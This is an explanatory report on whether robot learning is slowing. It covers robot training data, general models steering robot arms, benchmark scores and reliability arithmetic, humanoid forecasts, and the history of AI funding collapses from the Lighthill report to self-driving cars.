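More data wasn't always better. Ai and colleagues trained versions of the model on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry data, and on all of it. With ordinary training, adding the poorer demonstrations could make the results worse. When they labelled each recording with its speed, quality and mistakes, the model kept improving as they added data, because the operator could then ask for fast, high-quality work. They also found that removing the most varied fifth of their robot data hurt performance on new tasks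 much more than removing a random fifth. Two companies with the same number of hours of data could therefore get very different results.

The model often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, but only 60% to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues admit that with so much data they can't always tell whether a task is new. For longer tasks, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person first had to talk the robot through the steps. The researchers then used those instructions, without any new recordings of movements, to train a model that could guide the robot in the person's place.

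Businesses that use these models still need their own data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) reports that developers usually record demonstrations, train the model on them, test it on the robot and use its failures to decide what to record next. One company spent four days on this process to get a robot to smooth the edges of small metal parts.

### A general model that can steer an arm

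OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a general-purpose model that is surprisingly good with robots. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Its fifth attempt was very good. Other people had it slice cucumbers and drive a car around a car park. Astra chose the exact positions of the gripper itself, without relying on a robotics model to carry out its instructions.

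Berman and colleagues found in their kitchen tests that earlier general models could do much less. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports that models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro struggled to write control programs for seven tasks when they had no ready-made functions. But there were already signs of improvement. Overall scores on a set of robot tests by Anthropic ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview.

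Astra also briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. Leading it is a modest achievement, since Xiaomi's model had done so in July with a success rate of 13.9%. Astra has to pause for seconds at a time to compute its next movement and is far too large to run on board a robot. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that it was "not very useful" yet but had shocked people in the field. Another researcher thought a single large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement, while a third doubted that a model so slow to react could take over.

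The speed problem could ease without more robot data. Google's largest RT-2 model issued one to three commands a second in 2023, while GEN-1.5 issues 100. Williams also expects roboticists to use Astra to create simulated scenes and training data, which could transfer some of its knowledge to smaller, faster models.

If Astra learned to control robots mainly from text, pictures and computer work, that would be strong evidence against the forecast, because models that AI companies build for other reasons would be learning much of what robots need from existing data. But Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, writes that OpenAI included first-person video and teleoperation data in Astra's pretraining. If so, Astra is good evidence that a general model can use such data, but weaker evidence that it can learn to control robots without it.

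Either way, robotics gains funding that doesn't depend on robot sales, because companies can use revenue from chatbots and coding tools to buy recordings. But if general models catch up with those of robotics start-ups, investors in the start-ups might lose money even while robots improve.

### Will robots follow language models?

Kyle Vedder, a co-author of the π0.7 paper, expects robot learning to repeat the history of language models. Vedder divides that history into three stages. From 2019 to 2023, companies trained ever larger models to imitate text from the web. They then began paying people to write better examples. Since 2024 they have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a math or programming problem and gets a score for its answer. Imitation had encouraged confident guesses, which usually look more like the right answer than an admission of ignorance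 does. Reinforcement learning made models more reliable by scoring whether the answer was right.

Vedder places robotics between the first two stages. Today's robots are unreliable, as early chatbots were, and DAgger requires people to keep correcting them by hand, which they can't do for every new task. Vedder proposes recreating real places in conventional physics simulators, letting robots practise there by trial and error, and then returning them to the real world.

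Vedder presents this as another case of Sutton's bitter lesson, but the simulators would need a lot of built-in physics. If Vedder is right, robotics will still need plenty of built-in structure, though the policies may need little of it.

The analogy with language is weakest for training in simulation. A language model that solves an equation during training has solved it, but a robot that folds a towel in simulation has done so only under approximate rules for cloth and friction, and reinforcement learning will exploit any error in those rules that earns a reward. Sartor and Thompson list this gap between simulation and reality among the main obstacles to producing robot data with computation. Vedder also concedes that robotics is "data poor" and has nothing like the web for the imitation stage. Levine, another co-author of the π0.7 paper, accepts simulation only as a supplement to real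 data.

Some evidence supports Vedder's view. Simulation has already worked for teaching robots to walk. GEN-1.5 can also copy a task from a demonstration recorded in a simulator, even though its pretraining contained no simulated data, which suggests that training on real-world data can help a model compensate for a simulator's flaws. But copying one short demonstration is much easier than learning a whole task in simulation, where small errors in the simulator can affect everything the robot learns.

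Robots may not need Vedder's simulators to follow a similar path. GEN-1 improved partly through reinforcement learning. Ai and colleagues also trained π0.7 on recordings of robots' own attempts, including some by specialised models trained with reinforcement learning to make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes. π0.7 matched those specialists without extra training on each task. Practising on real robots avoids the simulator's errors, but it is slow and needs many robots.

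Robot companies may also have less time than the makers of language models did. ChatGPT became popular in 2022, well before the reinforcement-learning stage, even though it often made things up. People could ignore a bad answer and try again. A household robot that fails as often would be much harder to sell, so its maker might have to pay for all three stages before earning much from any of them.

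## Whether robotics progress is slowing

The forecast's third link is a claim about the speed of progress, but people often support it with evidence about how capable robots are today. In April 2026, for example, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots still fail at about 88% of household tasks. That failure rate is high, but it is consistent with any rate of progress. If robots had failed at 94% of the same tasks a year earlier, their success rate would have doubled, from 6% to 12%. Estimating speed requires at least two measurements of the same tasks, and detecting a slowdown requires at least three, but robotics has few such series.

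### What robots could do in February 2026

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, give a detailed account of the level. They chose 14 tasks and looked for the best robot at each, whatever its shape. They asked how reliably and quickly it worked, what it cost, and whether it could cope with new places and objects. Then they placed each task in one of five stages:

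| Stage | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research (only fragments of the task shown) | Assemble IKEA furniture | Cook simple meals | |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects | Water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the rubbish | |
| Validated in the lab | Sort packages on a conveyor | Fold laundry; tidy a bedroom | |
| Pilot deployment | | | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
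| Production deployment | Pick and place varied items | | Survey and inspect under water |

Navigation is ahead mainly because it tolerates error. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. Warehouse picking reached production because companies can arrange a warehouse around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles items from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls a person when it gets stuck. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

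Most other object-handling tasks were still at the laboratory stage. One robot had plugged in four types of rigid connector without failing, taking 27 seconds for each, but no one had tried having a robot do the whole job inside a cramped computer case. The closest a robot had come to assembling furniture was at Berkeley, where one held planks of a single type in position while a person drove all the screws.

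Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck and found that companies rarely demonstrate it. Physical Intelligence, for instance, had shown its robot unlocking a door and a lockbox, but no other locks. The robot also turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks. Laundry and tidying were exceptions. For example, the company's π0.6 model had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Speed mattered less, because a slow robot can compensate by working 20 hours a day.

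This supports the view that learned policies struggle outside their training data. But Rivière and Denain rated each task only once, so their ratings don't measure how fast robotics is progressing.

### The same tasks since February

Robot laundry folding has improved a little. π0.7, the successor to the model they examined, folded shirts with unfamiliar arms. Transferring a skill to a new body is harder to explain by similar training examples than transferring it to a new room.

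There are signs of progress in cooking too. Rivière and Denain's cooking task required a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, and they reported that no system had attempted this. Skild AI's S1 model has since attempted pancakes after a single video. This doesn't necessarily mean it can cook a full meal, but companies have at least begun to work on learning recipes from a few demonstrations.

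One widely reported example of transfer now looks weaker. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, supposedly without training on the task. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of MIT Technology Review's October 2026 report on humanoids, Physical Intelligence has since discovered that the model's training data did include a little material related to the task, which could account for how well the robot did.

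In warehouses, a robot's setup time may matter more than any new skill. 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a picking station that runs on a model from the start-up Manifold AI. In one week, the team designed the system, collected data, trained the model and put the station to work. The station then handled about 500 items an hour and ran for three days without an error. That would be about 36,000 items if it ran around the clock, though the report doesn't define an error. If each new customer takes a week to set up, a company can plan for the expense of adapting a model that transfers poorly.

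Robots sold for home use have changed less. In February, Rivière and Denain noted that 1X's $20,000 Neo did not appear to be acting autonomously when it watered plants in a demonstration. According to *Media Monitor*, Neo still needed a remote operator for most tasks in October.

### Scores on fixed tests

A benchmark, which gives every model the same tasks, allows a cleaner comparison over time. RoboLab-120 consists of 120 simulated tasks for a robot arm, mostly picking things up and putting them down. NVIDIA runs it and publishes the scores. Together with an account of the June rankings in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, by the roboticist Chris Paxton, they yield three successive leaders:

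| Period | Leading policy | Success, all tasks | Success, complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until about June 2026 | π0.5 | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| June 2026 | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 36.8% | 25.3% |
| December 2026 | AMP1 | 86.0% | 79.1% |

Progress sped up on this test, where the best score rose by 9 points and then by 49. Each policy made at least 1,200 attempts, so chance could shift a score by only about 3 points.

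More robot data may not be the reason for this progress. NVIDIA classes both AMP1 and the runner-up, which scored 57.1%, as "agentic LMs", or language models that work as agents. The best policy of any other type scored 51.0%. An agent can draw on what its language model learned from text and pictures, so the forecast's assumption that progress must wait for robot data looks doubtful here. Anthropic found a similar trend when it had language models supervise a pretrained robot policy. Earlier models interfered in ways that destroyed most of the policy's value, while the best recent ones preserved most of it.

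A system with built-in structure has also done well on this leaderboard. Cosmic, which combines a task and motion planner with pretrained models, scored 42.3% with about 350 million parameters, about the same as a learned policy with twenty times as many. Learned policies had dominated the leaderboard in June.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test of the same name in July, with 42 simulated tasks, 18 real ones and results for 30 policies. Some tasks put up to 25 distracting objects on the table. In others, the robot has to remember something it can no longer see. In one of these, an object disappears along a conveyor belt, and the robot must later pick out another of the same kind. Xiaomi's model led the simulated tasks that month with a success rate of 13.9%. 环球网 reports that by 1 December Manifold AI's model led with 36.05%, achieved without an agent's help.

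Part of that lead comes from the memory tasks, where the model succeeded 62% of the time. That implies an average of roughly 30% on everything else. Even so, the top score more than doubled in five months, which is fast, though scores from two dates aren't enough to tell whether the pace changed in between.

Both series come from simulation. In an article about RoboLab, NVIDIA warns that when developers train and test a model in the same simulated scenes, the model may score highly only because it has memorised them. RoboLab was meant to avoid this, and NVIDIA says that RoboLab ranks policies in much the same order as RoboArena, a test on real robots. This suggests that the order is reliable, but not that a policy that succeeds 86% of the time in simulation would do so in a real kitchen.

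RoboArena itself can't easily supply that number. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, set it up as a network of evaluators who test policies on real robots. Evaluators compare policies in pairs, and the results feed into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. In the standard version, the chance that policy A beats policy B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 200 points means that A should win about 76% of the time. Only the difference between ratings matters, so if every policy became twice as reliable overnight, the ratings could stay exactly where they were. RoboArena is useful for choosing a policy, but its ratings alone are a poor measure of how fast the field is moving.

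### Why an old model stayed near the top

In June, Paxton noticed that π0.5, released in 2025, was still near the top of RoboLab, which does look like a slowdown. Older models stayed competitive much longer in robotics than in language, where new ones soon displace them. No single model led all the rankings Paxton examined, which also included RoboArena and the more varied MolmoSpaces.

Slow progress would explain this, but Paxton thinks data is almost certainly part of the reason. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on tens of thousands of hours of good recordings from real robots, which many newer competitors had not been able to match. That would support the forecast's second link, at least for companies without much money. Paxton also suggests that benchmarks such as RoboArena may be so easy that they can't distinguish a good policy from a better one.

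Rankings also depend on which models are entered. RoboLab's doesn't include π0.6, π0.7 or any of Generalist's models, and an old model can stay near the top of a public list because its successors were never entered. π0.5 has since lost its high position on RoboLab, falling to fifteenth out of 21 by December, so its position in June did not prove that progress had stalled.

Better tests would help, but testing robots is expensive because someone has to buy the hardware and put every object back after each attempt. Paxton's HomeRobot challenge at Meta used a $25,000 robot, which he now thinks was too expensive for wide participation. The organisers also spent much of their time fixing faults in the simulator. Chen and colleagues say that results from real robots are hard to reproduce when laboratories differ in their equipment, room layout and way of resetting the scene. Their solution is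 a standard test station that developers can use remotely.

Because real-world testing is expensive, many comparisons use few attempts. A policy that truly succeeds half the time will usually score between two and eight successes in ten attempts, so a test that small can hide a large improvement or show one that isn't real. High reliability is even harder to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts, testers would need almost 3,000 attempts without a failure. At two minutes each, that would take about 100 hours for one task.

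In *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, Paxton favours tournaments because they need fewer expensive trials and because many people supply a changing set of tasks, which makes it harder to tune a policy to the test. RoboArena had accumulated 10,783 attempts in 3,883 sessions by 17 July 2026, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026).

Tournaments have their own weakness because the evaluators may have a stake in the result. Some teams that volunteered to judge policies for RoboArena often failed to complete their comparisons, which Paxton treats as benchmark hacking. Leaving out results can distort a ranking even if every reported result is honest. If two policies are equally good and a team drops half of its own policy's losses, that policy will appear to win two thirds of the time. RoboArena now marks models with few evaluations. In June Paxton considered RoboLab safe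 from such problems because NVIDIA's staff ran every test. NVIDIA has since paused submissions while it revises the process.

### From a good video to a useful robot

A demonstration video needs only one successful take, and a robot that completes a task one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 takes. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that companies can also arrange the scene to avoid difficulties, or edit the footage to make the robot seem faster and more reliable than it is. *Media Monitor* adds that demonstrations often conceal a remote operator or scripted movements.

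A product has to succeed nearly every time, which gets much harder as tasks get longer. If a robot succeeds at each of n steps with probability p, regardless of what happened before, it completes the whole task with probability pⁿ:

| Success per step | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

Clearing a table and loading a dishwasher could easily take 20 steps. A robot that succeeded at 99% of steps would look superb in a video, but it would fail to finish the job after almost one meal in five. To finish 99% of the time, it would need to succeed at 99.95% of steps.

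The formula underestimates how often robots finish a task if they can notice their mistakes and try again. If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time and can always make one independent second attempt, its success rate per step rises to 99.99%, and it completes all 20 steps 99.8% of the time. Figure's humanoid recovered from small fumbles in this way during an hour of sorting packages.

Customers also differ in how much failure they will accept. Rivière and Denain put the reliability needed for warehouse picking at over 99%, but think a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability could find a large market at around $20,000. For a 20-step job, 90% overall still requires about 99.5% per step. If a household asked for 30 jobs a day, a robot that completed 99% of them would fail about twice a week, which may be tolerable if the failures are as minor as dropped towels.

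Success rates on long tasks make it hard to judge how fast robots are improving. If robots halved their failure rate per step every year, starting from 10%, their success rate on 20-step tasks would rise from 12% to 36%, 60%, 78% and then 88%. The yearly gains would shrink after the second year even though the failure rate per step kept halving. A benchmark score that levels off near the top is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown.

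The same conversion gives a fairer view of the recent gains. If every benchmark task had 20 equally difficult steps, the best failure rate per step on RoboDojo would have fallen from 9.4% in July to 5.0% in December. On RoboLab it would have fallen from 4.9% in June to about 0.75%. These figures are rough because real tasks vary. But RoboLab's leader would still have to cut its failure rate per step by a factor of 15 to complete 99% of the benchmark's tasks, which are simulated and take place on a table.

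### Forecasts for humanoids

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Rodney Brooks (2026) repeats two predictions about humanoids from March 2025, both for the decade that ends on 1 January 2036. He expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands" even after that date. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers develop new types of mechanical systems. In February 2026, Brooks told Fortune that Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants was "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*).

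Brooks also grades the predictions he made in 2018 about self-driving cars, AI, robotics and space travel as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In 2026 he judged that they had held up well but he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. He uses another category, "hemming and hawing", for technology that seems to have arrived while people behind the scenes still do part of the work, as would be the case for a home robot with a remote operator.

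That record gives Brooks's predictions about humanoid robots some weight. But his prediction about hands compares robots with people, and a robot can be worth buying even if its hands are much worse than ours. Brooks also admits that he did not foresee how fast SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket, by 38% a year for eight years. A humanoid maker that grew at a similar rate would surprise him in the same way.

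Newman gives a reason to think Brooks may be right about hands even if data becomes plentiful. Some robot hands have up to 27 independent movements, more than a human hand, and some fingertips contain thousands of touch sensors. But no robot hand yet combines human levels of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability, and the tiny sensors don't survive heavy use. Progress could therefore slow because of hardware limits, which neither more demonstrations nor better priors would fix.

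Others disagree about when robots will be useful in homes. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics estimates that it will take ten years, according to *Media Monitor*. At Davos in January 2026, Yann LeCun said that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026), published seven weeks after MIT Technology Review's sceptical report, argued that humanoids would arrive sooner than people think, perhaps in homes first.

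Doubts about the promises can be justified even if progress is speeding up. Jensen Huang's claim that humanoids would match human ability in 2026 would have required an extraordinary rate of improvement. Companies can therefore miss their deadlines (the forecast's fourth link) even if research doesn't slow down (the third). This makes the forecast somewhat stronger than it first appears, because investors could be disappointed either way.

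### Research speed and deployment speed

Brooks warns against assuming that research, hype and large-scale deployment all move at the same speed. Much of the apparent conflict in the evidence disappears when they are considered separately. Research results improved quickly in 2026. The top scores on RoboLab and RoboDojo rose sharply within six months, and robots began to attempt tasks after a single demonstration. Robots' work in homes and factories has changed more slowly. Agility's robots still do only simple jobs such as moving bins, according to *Media Monitor*, and Neo still depends on its operators.

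The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that robot learning has already slowed. It doesn't rule out a later slowdown, especially if recent gains came from connecting robots to existing language models, because the initial gain from doing so comes only once. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) predicts that the speed of future advances will depend on good training data and on how well engineers combine large models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world.

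Neither benchmark can show how quickly robots are becoming useful outside the laboratory. For self-driving taxis, Brooks considers the key measure to be how often humans have to intervene, because that determines whether the service makes a profit. The same measure would suit home robots. If Neo's operators had to step in half as often each year as the year before, that would be good evidence of progress.

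## How earlier collapses in AI funding came about

If robot companies miss their deadlines, investors won't necessarily give up on them, let alone on the rest of AI. People who expect a collapse argue mainly from history. Funders have retreated from AI, or from a large part of it, at least three times: from basic research in the 1970s, from expert systems in the late 1980s, and from self-driving cars between about 2018 and 2024. Each time, people had promised too much, but they had used very different methods, and some had built a great deal of knowledge into their machines.

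### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months on the subject. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from four other scientists.

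Respected scientists wrote to Lighthill that an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Yet most of the researchers he consulted admitted they were disappointed with the field's progress over the previous 25 years.

Much of the work he reviewed treated thinking as a search. A program listed the actions open to it, worked out where each would lead, and continued until it found a sequence that reached the goal. If n actions are available at each step and the solution takes r steps, the number of possible sequences is

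nʳ

If a machine can choose among 10 actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of 5 steps and 10²⁰ of 20 steps. Checking all the 20-step sequences at a million a second would take about 3 million years, and a computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time. Lighthill called this growth the combinatorial explosion and singled it out as a general cause of the field's disappointments.

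Lighthill concluded that programs were effective "when and only when" their programmers had supplied substantial knowledge of the problem. Chess programs judged positions with a formula based on human experience and played about as well as a county club player. Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, succeeded because its designers had put in a lot of detailed chemistry. General problem-solving programs, which lacked such knowledge, had always disappointed.

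He was hardest on robots. He divided AI into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and a category meant to connect them, which he labelled "Building Robots" although it also included chess and language programs. The robots of the time moved blocks around on tables. Telling everyday objects apart, even against a plain background, took a discouraging amount of computer time, and engineers had found it extremely difficult to give a machine the hand-eye coordination that an octopus can learn. Meanwhile, a British firm had used classical control engineering to build an automatic landing system that outperformed pilots. Regulators had certified it only after seeing convincing evidence that it would fail less than once in 10 million landings.

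Parts of this resemble today's debate. Goldberg points out that the number of possible motions grows exponentially with the number of ways a hand can move, which is a form of combinatorial explosion. Lighthill also thought that general methods had failed because they lacked specific knowledge, so this episode is the best historical support for the technical half of the forecast. But the programs he criticised learned little from data. A policy trained on demonstrations doesn't search through every sequence of motions, and its failures usually come from situations unlike any in its training data.

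### The replies and the cuts

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that finding ways round it was one of the aims of basic research. He also gave a good reason to build robots. People who give a program tidy descriptions of the world do much of its work without noticing, and they discover what they have left out only when a machine has to take its input directly from the world. Donald Michie, who led AI research at the University of Edinburgh, compared experimental robots to the wind tunnels in which engineers test theories of flight.

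Michie also complained that Lighthill had not asked leading American researchers for their views, although the United States was putting at least 20 times as much effort into the field as Britain. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy noted in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill referred to many authors but no specific papers.

The four replies gave AI mixed support. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill and called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a varied set of activities. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a colleague of Michie's at Edinburgh, thought AI was valuable mainly for what it could reveal about human thought. Even Sutherland believed that much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and that the country had too few good researchers to use £1 million straight away.

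Funding for basic AI research in Britain then dried up quickly, according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), an article by a Royal Society archivist. Disappointing results were only part of the reason. The research council was worried about the cost of the American computers that Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted. Michie's department was also quarrelling so badly over administrative work and access to equipment that the university considered splitting it. The historian Jon Agar later found the letter in which the council's chairman had invited Lighthill to write the survey. On a panel recorded in Handby's *The Coming AI Tsunami*, Agar called the letter "an incredible steer" and said that the crash in funding had many causes.

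It is still surprising that Lighthill's two-month survey, which made no costed recommendations, had so much effect. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Lam (1990), a former civil servant, offers an explanation based on serving on a jury and a government research board during the same period. In both groups, Lam noticed, members who had no opinion of their own waited for someone to express a strong one and then adopted it. Lam thinks the scientific establishment responded to Lighthill's survey in the same way, especially the great majority who never read it.

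The loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. AI research continued in Britain, but the government launched no major new programme until Alvey in the early 1980s. Lam attributes the revival mainly to Japan's Fifth Generation programme, a national plan to build computers that could reason. Foreign competition seems to have done more to end the slump than any technical answer to Lighthill.

Lam judged that Lighthill had probably been right more often than wrong. By 1990 nobody had brought a continuous speech recognition system to market. Machine translation had turned out better than Lighthill expected, though largely through conventional computing, and he had not foreseen the revival of neural networks. He had also reported that researchers generally thought broad systems that learned and handled a large body of knowledge were unrealistic before the end of the century. That view proved correct,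 but it shows that a sound technical judgement can still be a poor guide to what is worth funding in the long term.

### The American cuts

The United States had already had a sector slump, in machine translation. In 1966 a government committee known as ALPAC concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and cost twice as much. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the committee's report ended substantial American funding for the field for about twenty years. For years afterwards, researchers tended to keep quiet about any interest in it.

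Broader cuts followed in the early 1970s. According to Technology's Stories, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later renamed DARPA), began to reduce AI funding when researchers failed to produce the thinking machines they had promised. Congress had also passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969, which barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct military purpose. The National Academies note that most federal support for AI has come from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department, so a change in its policy could affect most of the field.

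Historians disagree about how bad the 1970s were for AI. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that the AI community grew steadily during the decade despite its failures. Agar told Handby's panel that Lighthill's criticism set off cuts around the world. Both accounts may be partly right, since a growing number of researchers could have been sharing a smaller budget. The evidence for a long slump is strongest in Britain, where one council made most of the funding decisions.

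### Expert systems and Strategic Computing

In the 1980s companies bet on programs with as much built-in knowledge as possible. Engineers interviewed specialists, wrote down their knowledge as rules, and called the result an expert system. Defense Media Network describes an early example, MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe created at Stanford in the early 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections. It had about 600 rules. If bacteria were found in a normally sterile part of the body and had probably entered through the gut, one rule counted this as fairly strong evidence that they belonged to a particular group. The program started from a possible conclusion, such as a type of bacteria, and checked whether the conditions of the rules supporting it were met. It asked the doctor for any symptoms or test results it still needed. It was 69% accurate on a set of test cases.

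Companies were more impressed by R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the Digital Equipment Corporation. The company used it to work out which components each customer's computer needed. Its success encouraged other companies to set up AI groups. Many bought Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. Start-ups such as Symbolics grew quickly by selling them.

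Governments invested too. Japan started its Fifth Generation programme in 1982 and planned to run it for ten years. DARPA responded in 1983 with Strategic Computing and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. The agency promised the armed forces three applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

### The warning of 1984

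By August 1984, some researchers were already worried that AI funding could collapse. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) transcribes a panel held that month at the American AI conference. Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired it, described a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse as its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll", the Fifth Generation would make no progress, every start-up would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Researchers would then be unable to get money for anything connected with AI and would hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people already called this an "AI Winter", but he thought neither this scenario nor a milder version was very likely.

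Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried, and described how a collapse might spread:

1. Large companies set up AI groups but can't find enough trained people to staff them.
2. The groups produce less than the companies expected.
3. The companies' presidents complain to senior officials at the Pentagon, above the level of DARPA.

Schank feared that the government would then stop paying for AI research. He told the audience that the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant", although later retellings often include newspapers in this chain reaction. To him, business leaders mattered because they could influence the people who controlled research budgets. He also worried that start-ups were drawing researchers away from the hard scientific problems, which would leave the field with little to offer when customers became impatient.

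John McDermott, the developer of R1, doubted that this chain of events would occur. Customers might be wrong about which tasks an AI program could do, how much training its builders needed, how many projects would succeed, or whether a finished program would make mistakes. Even so, he thought they would become better informed and stay, provided that a reasonable share of the systems proved useful. The argument was sensible, but he had trouble supporting it. When someone in the audience asked for successful systems other than R1, he named several but didn't know how most of the companies were using them.

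Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some AI companies to fail while government funding held steady or grew. He had spent about three years at a Navy electronics command, where practically every computing project he looked at ran into trouble, and many finished late or over budget. The Navy kept buying such systems because there were also many successes, some of them important.

### How the second boom ended

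Drew McDermott's worst case came fairly close to happening. DARPA's eight-wheeled autonomous vehicle followed a road near Denver at about 3 kilometres an hour in 1985 and went several times faster by 1987. But its vision software made errors when there were shadows or the light changed, and the vehicle was still far from useful to an army. DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s.

Expert systems needed someone to revise their rules whenever a company changed its products or practices, and in a system with thousands of rules, changing one could cause errors elsewhere. They also handled unfamiliar cases badly, because they had no common sense to use when no rule applied. Some remained useful for years, but most did not save enough money to justify their cost.

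The Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987, partly because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run Lisp at a much lower price. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics followed in 1993. The shift to workstations had little to do with the quality of AI programs, since customers who still wanted AI software no longer needed special hardware.

Also in 1987, the mathematician Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing research office. Schwartz had a low opinion of expert systems and made deep cuts to the AI work in Strategic Computing, and the programme shifted towards high-performance computers. Japan ended its Fifth Generation programme in the early 1990s without producing the machines it had promised.

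Schank was right to worry about the Pentagon, but a DARPA official's own technical doubts were enough to bring about the cuts without pressure from angry company presidents. Ohlander was right about the companies but wrong about his agency, because DARPA was less patient with late projects than the Navy. John McDermott's argument failed mainly because it dealt with paying customers, while much of the money for AI research came from a government agency that could cut funding without consulting them.

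The slump has no clear end date, although in most accounts it lasted into the 1990s. Researchers gradually made progress with statistical methods that learned from data, often under names other than AI. On Handby's panel, Vassilis Galanos, who studies the history and sociology of AI, said that the early papers behind modern deep learning do not use the term "artificial intelligence". Drew McDermott had included this kind of renaming in his worst case. The renaming makes the slump hard to measure, because money for "AI" could fall while some of the same research continued as machine learning or pattern recognition.

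### Self-driving cars

Between 2015 and 2018, carmakers and technology companies promised that cars would soon drive themselves. Elon Musk said in December 2015 that Tesla was about two years from complete autonomy. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing fleets by 2021. General Motors, which had bought the start-up Cruise, planned to open a robotaxi service in 2019. Brooks later counted these deadlines among the many that companies had missed.

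Most of the leading developers of self-driving cars used a similar design. They first mapped a city in detail, including its lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. To work out exactly where it was, the car compared this map with readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Neural networks picked out other vehicles and pedestrians and predicted how they would move, and a planner chose a path that obeyed rules engineers had written. These systems learned a lot from data, but they had far more built-in structure than a robot policy that goes straight from images to actions.

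Self-driving cars soon coped with ordinary traffic, but rare events were much harder to handle. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver on board struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020. Progress was also too slow for the carmakers, which had other uses for the money. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off. Ford switched to working on driver assistance, which it could sell much sooner.

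Cruise lasted two years longer. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition.

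Much of that competition came from Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009. Its parent company, Alphabet, kept funding it while others gave up. Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, and by August 2024 it was providing 100,000 paid rides a week. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 a week, which meant the number of rides had doubled about every nine months. That month it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion.

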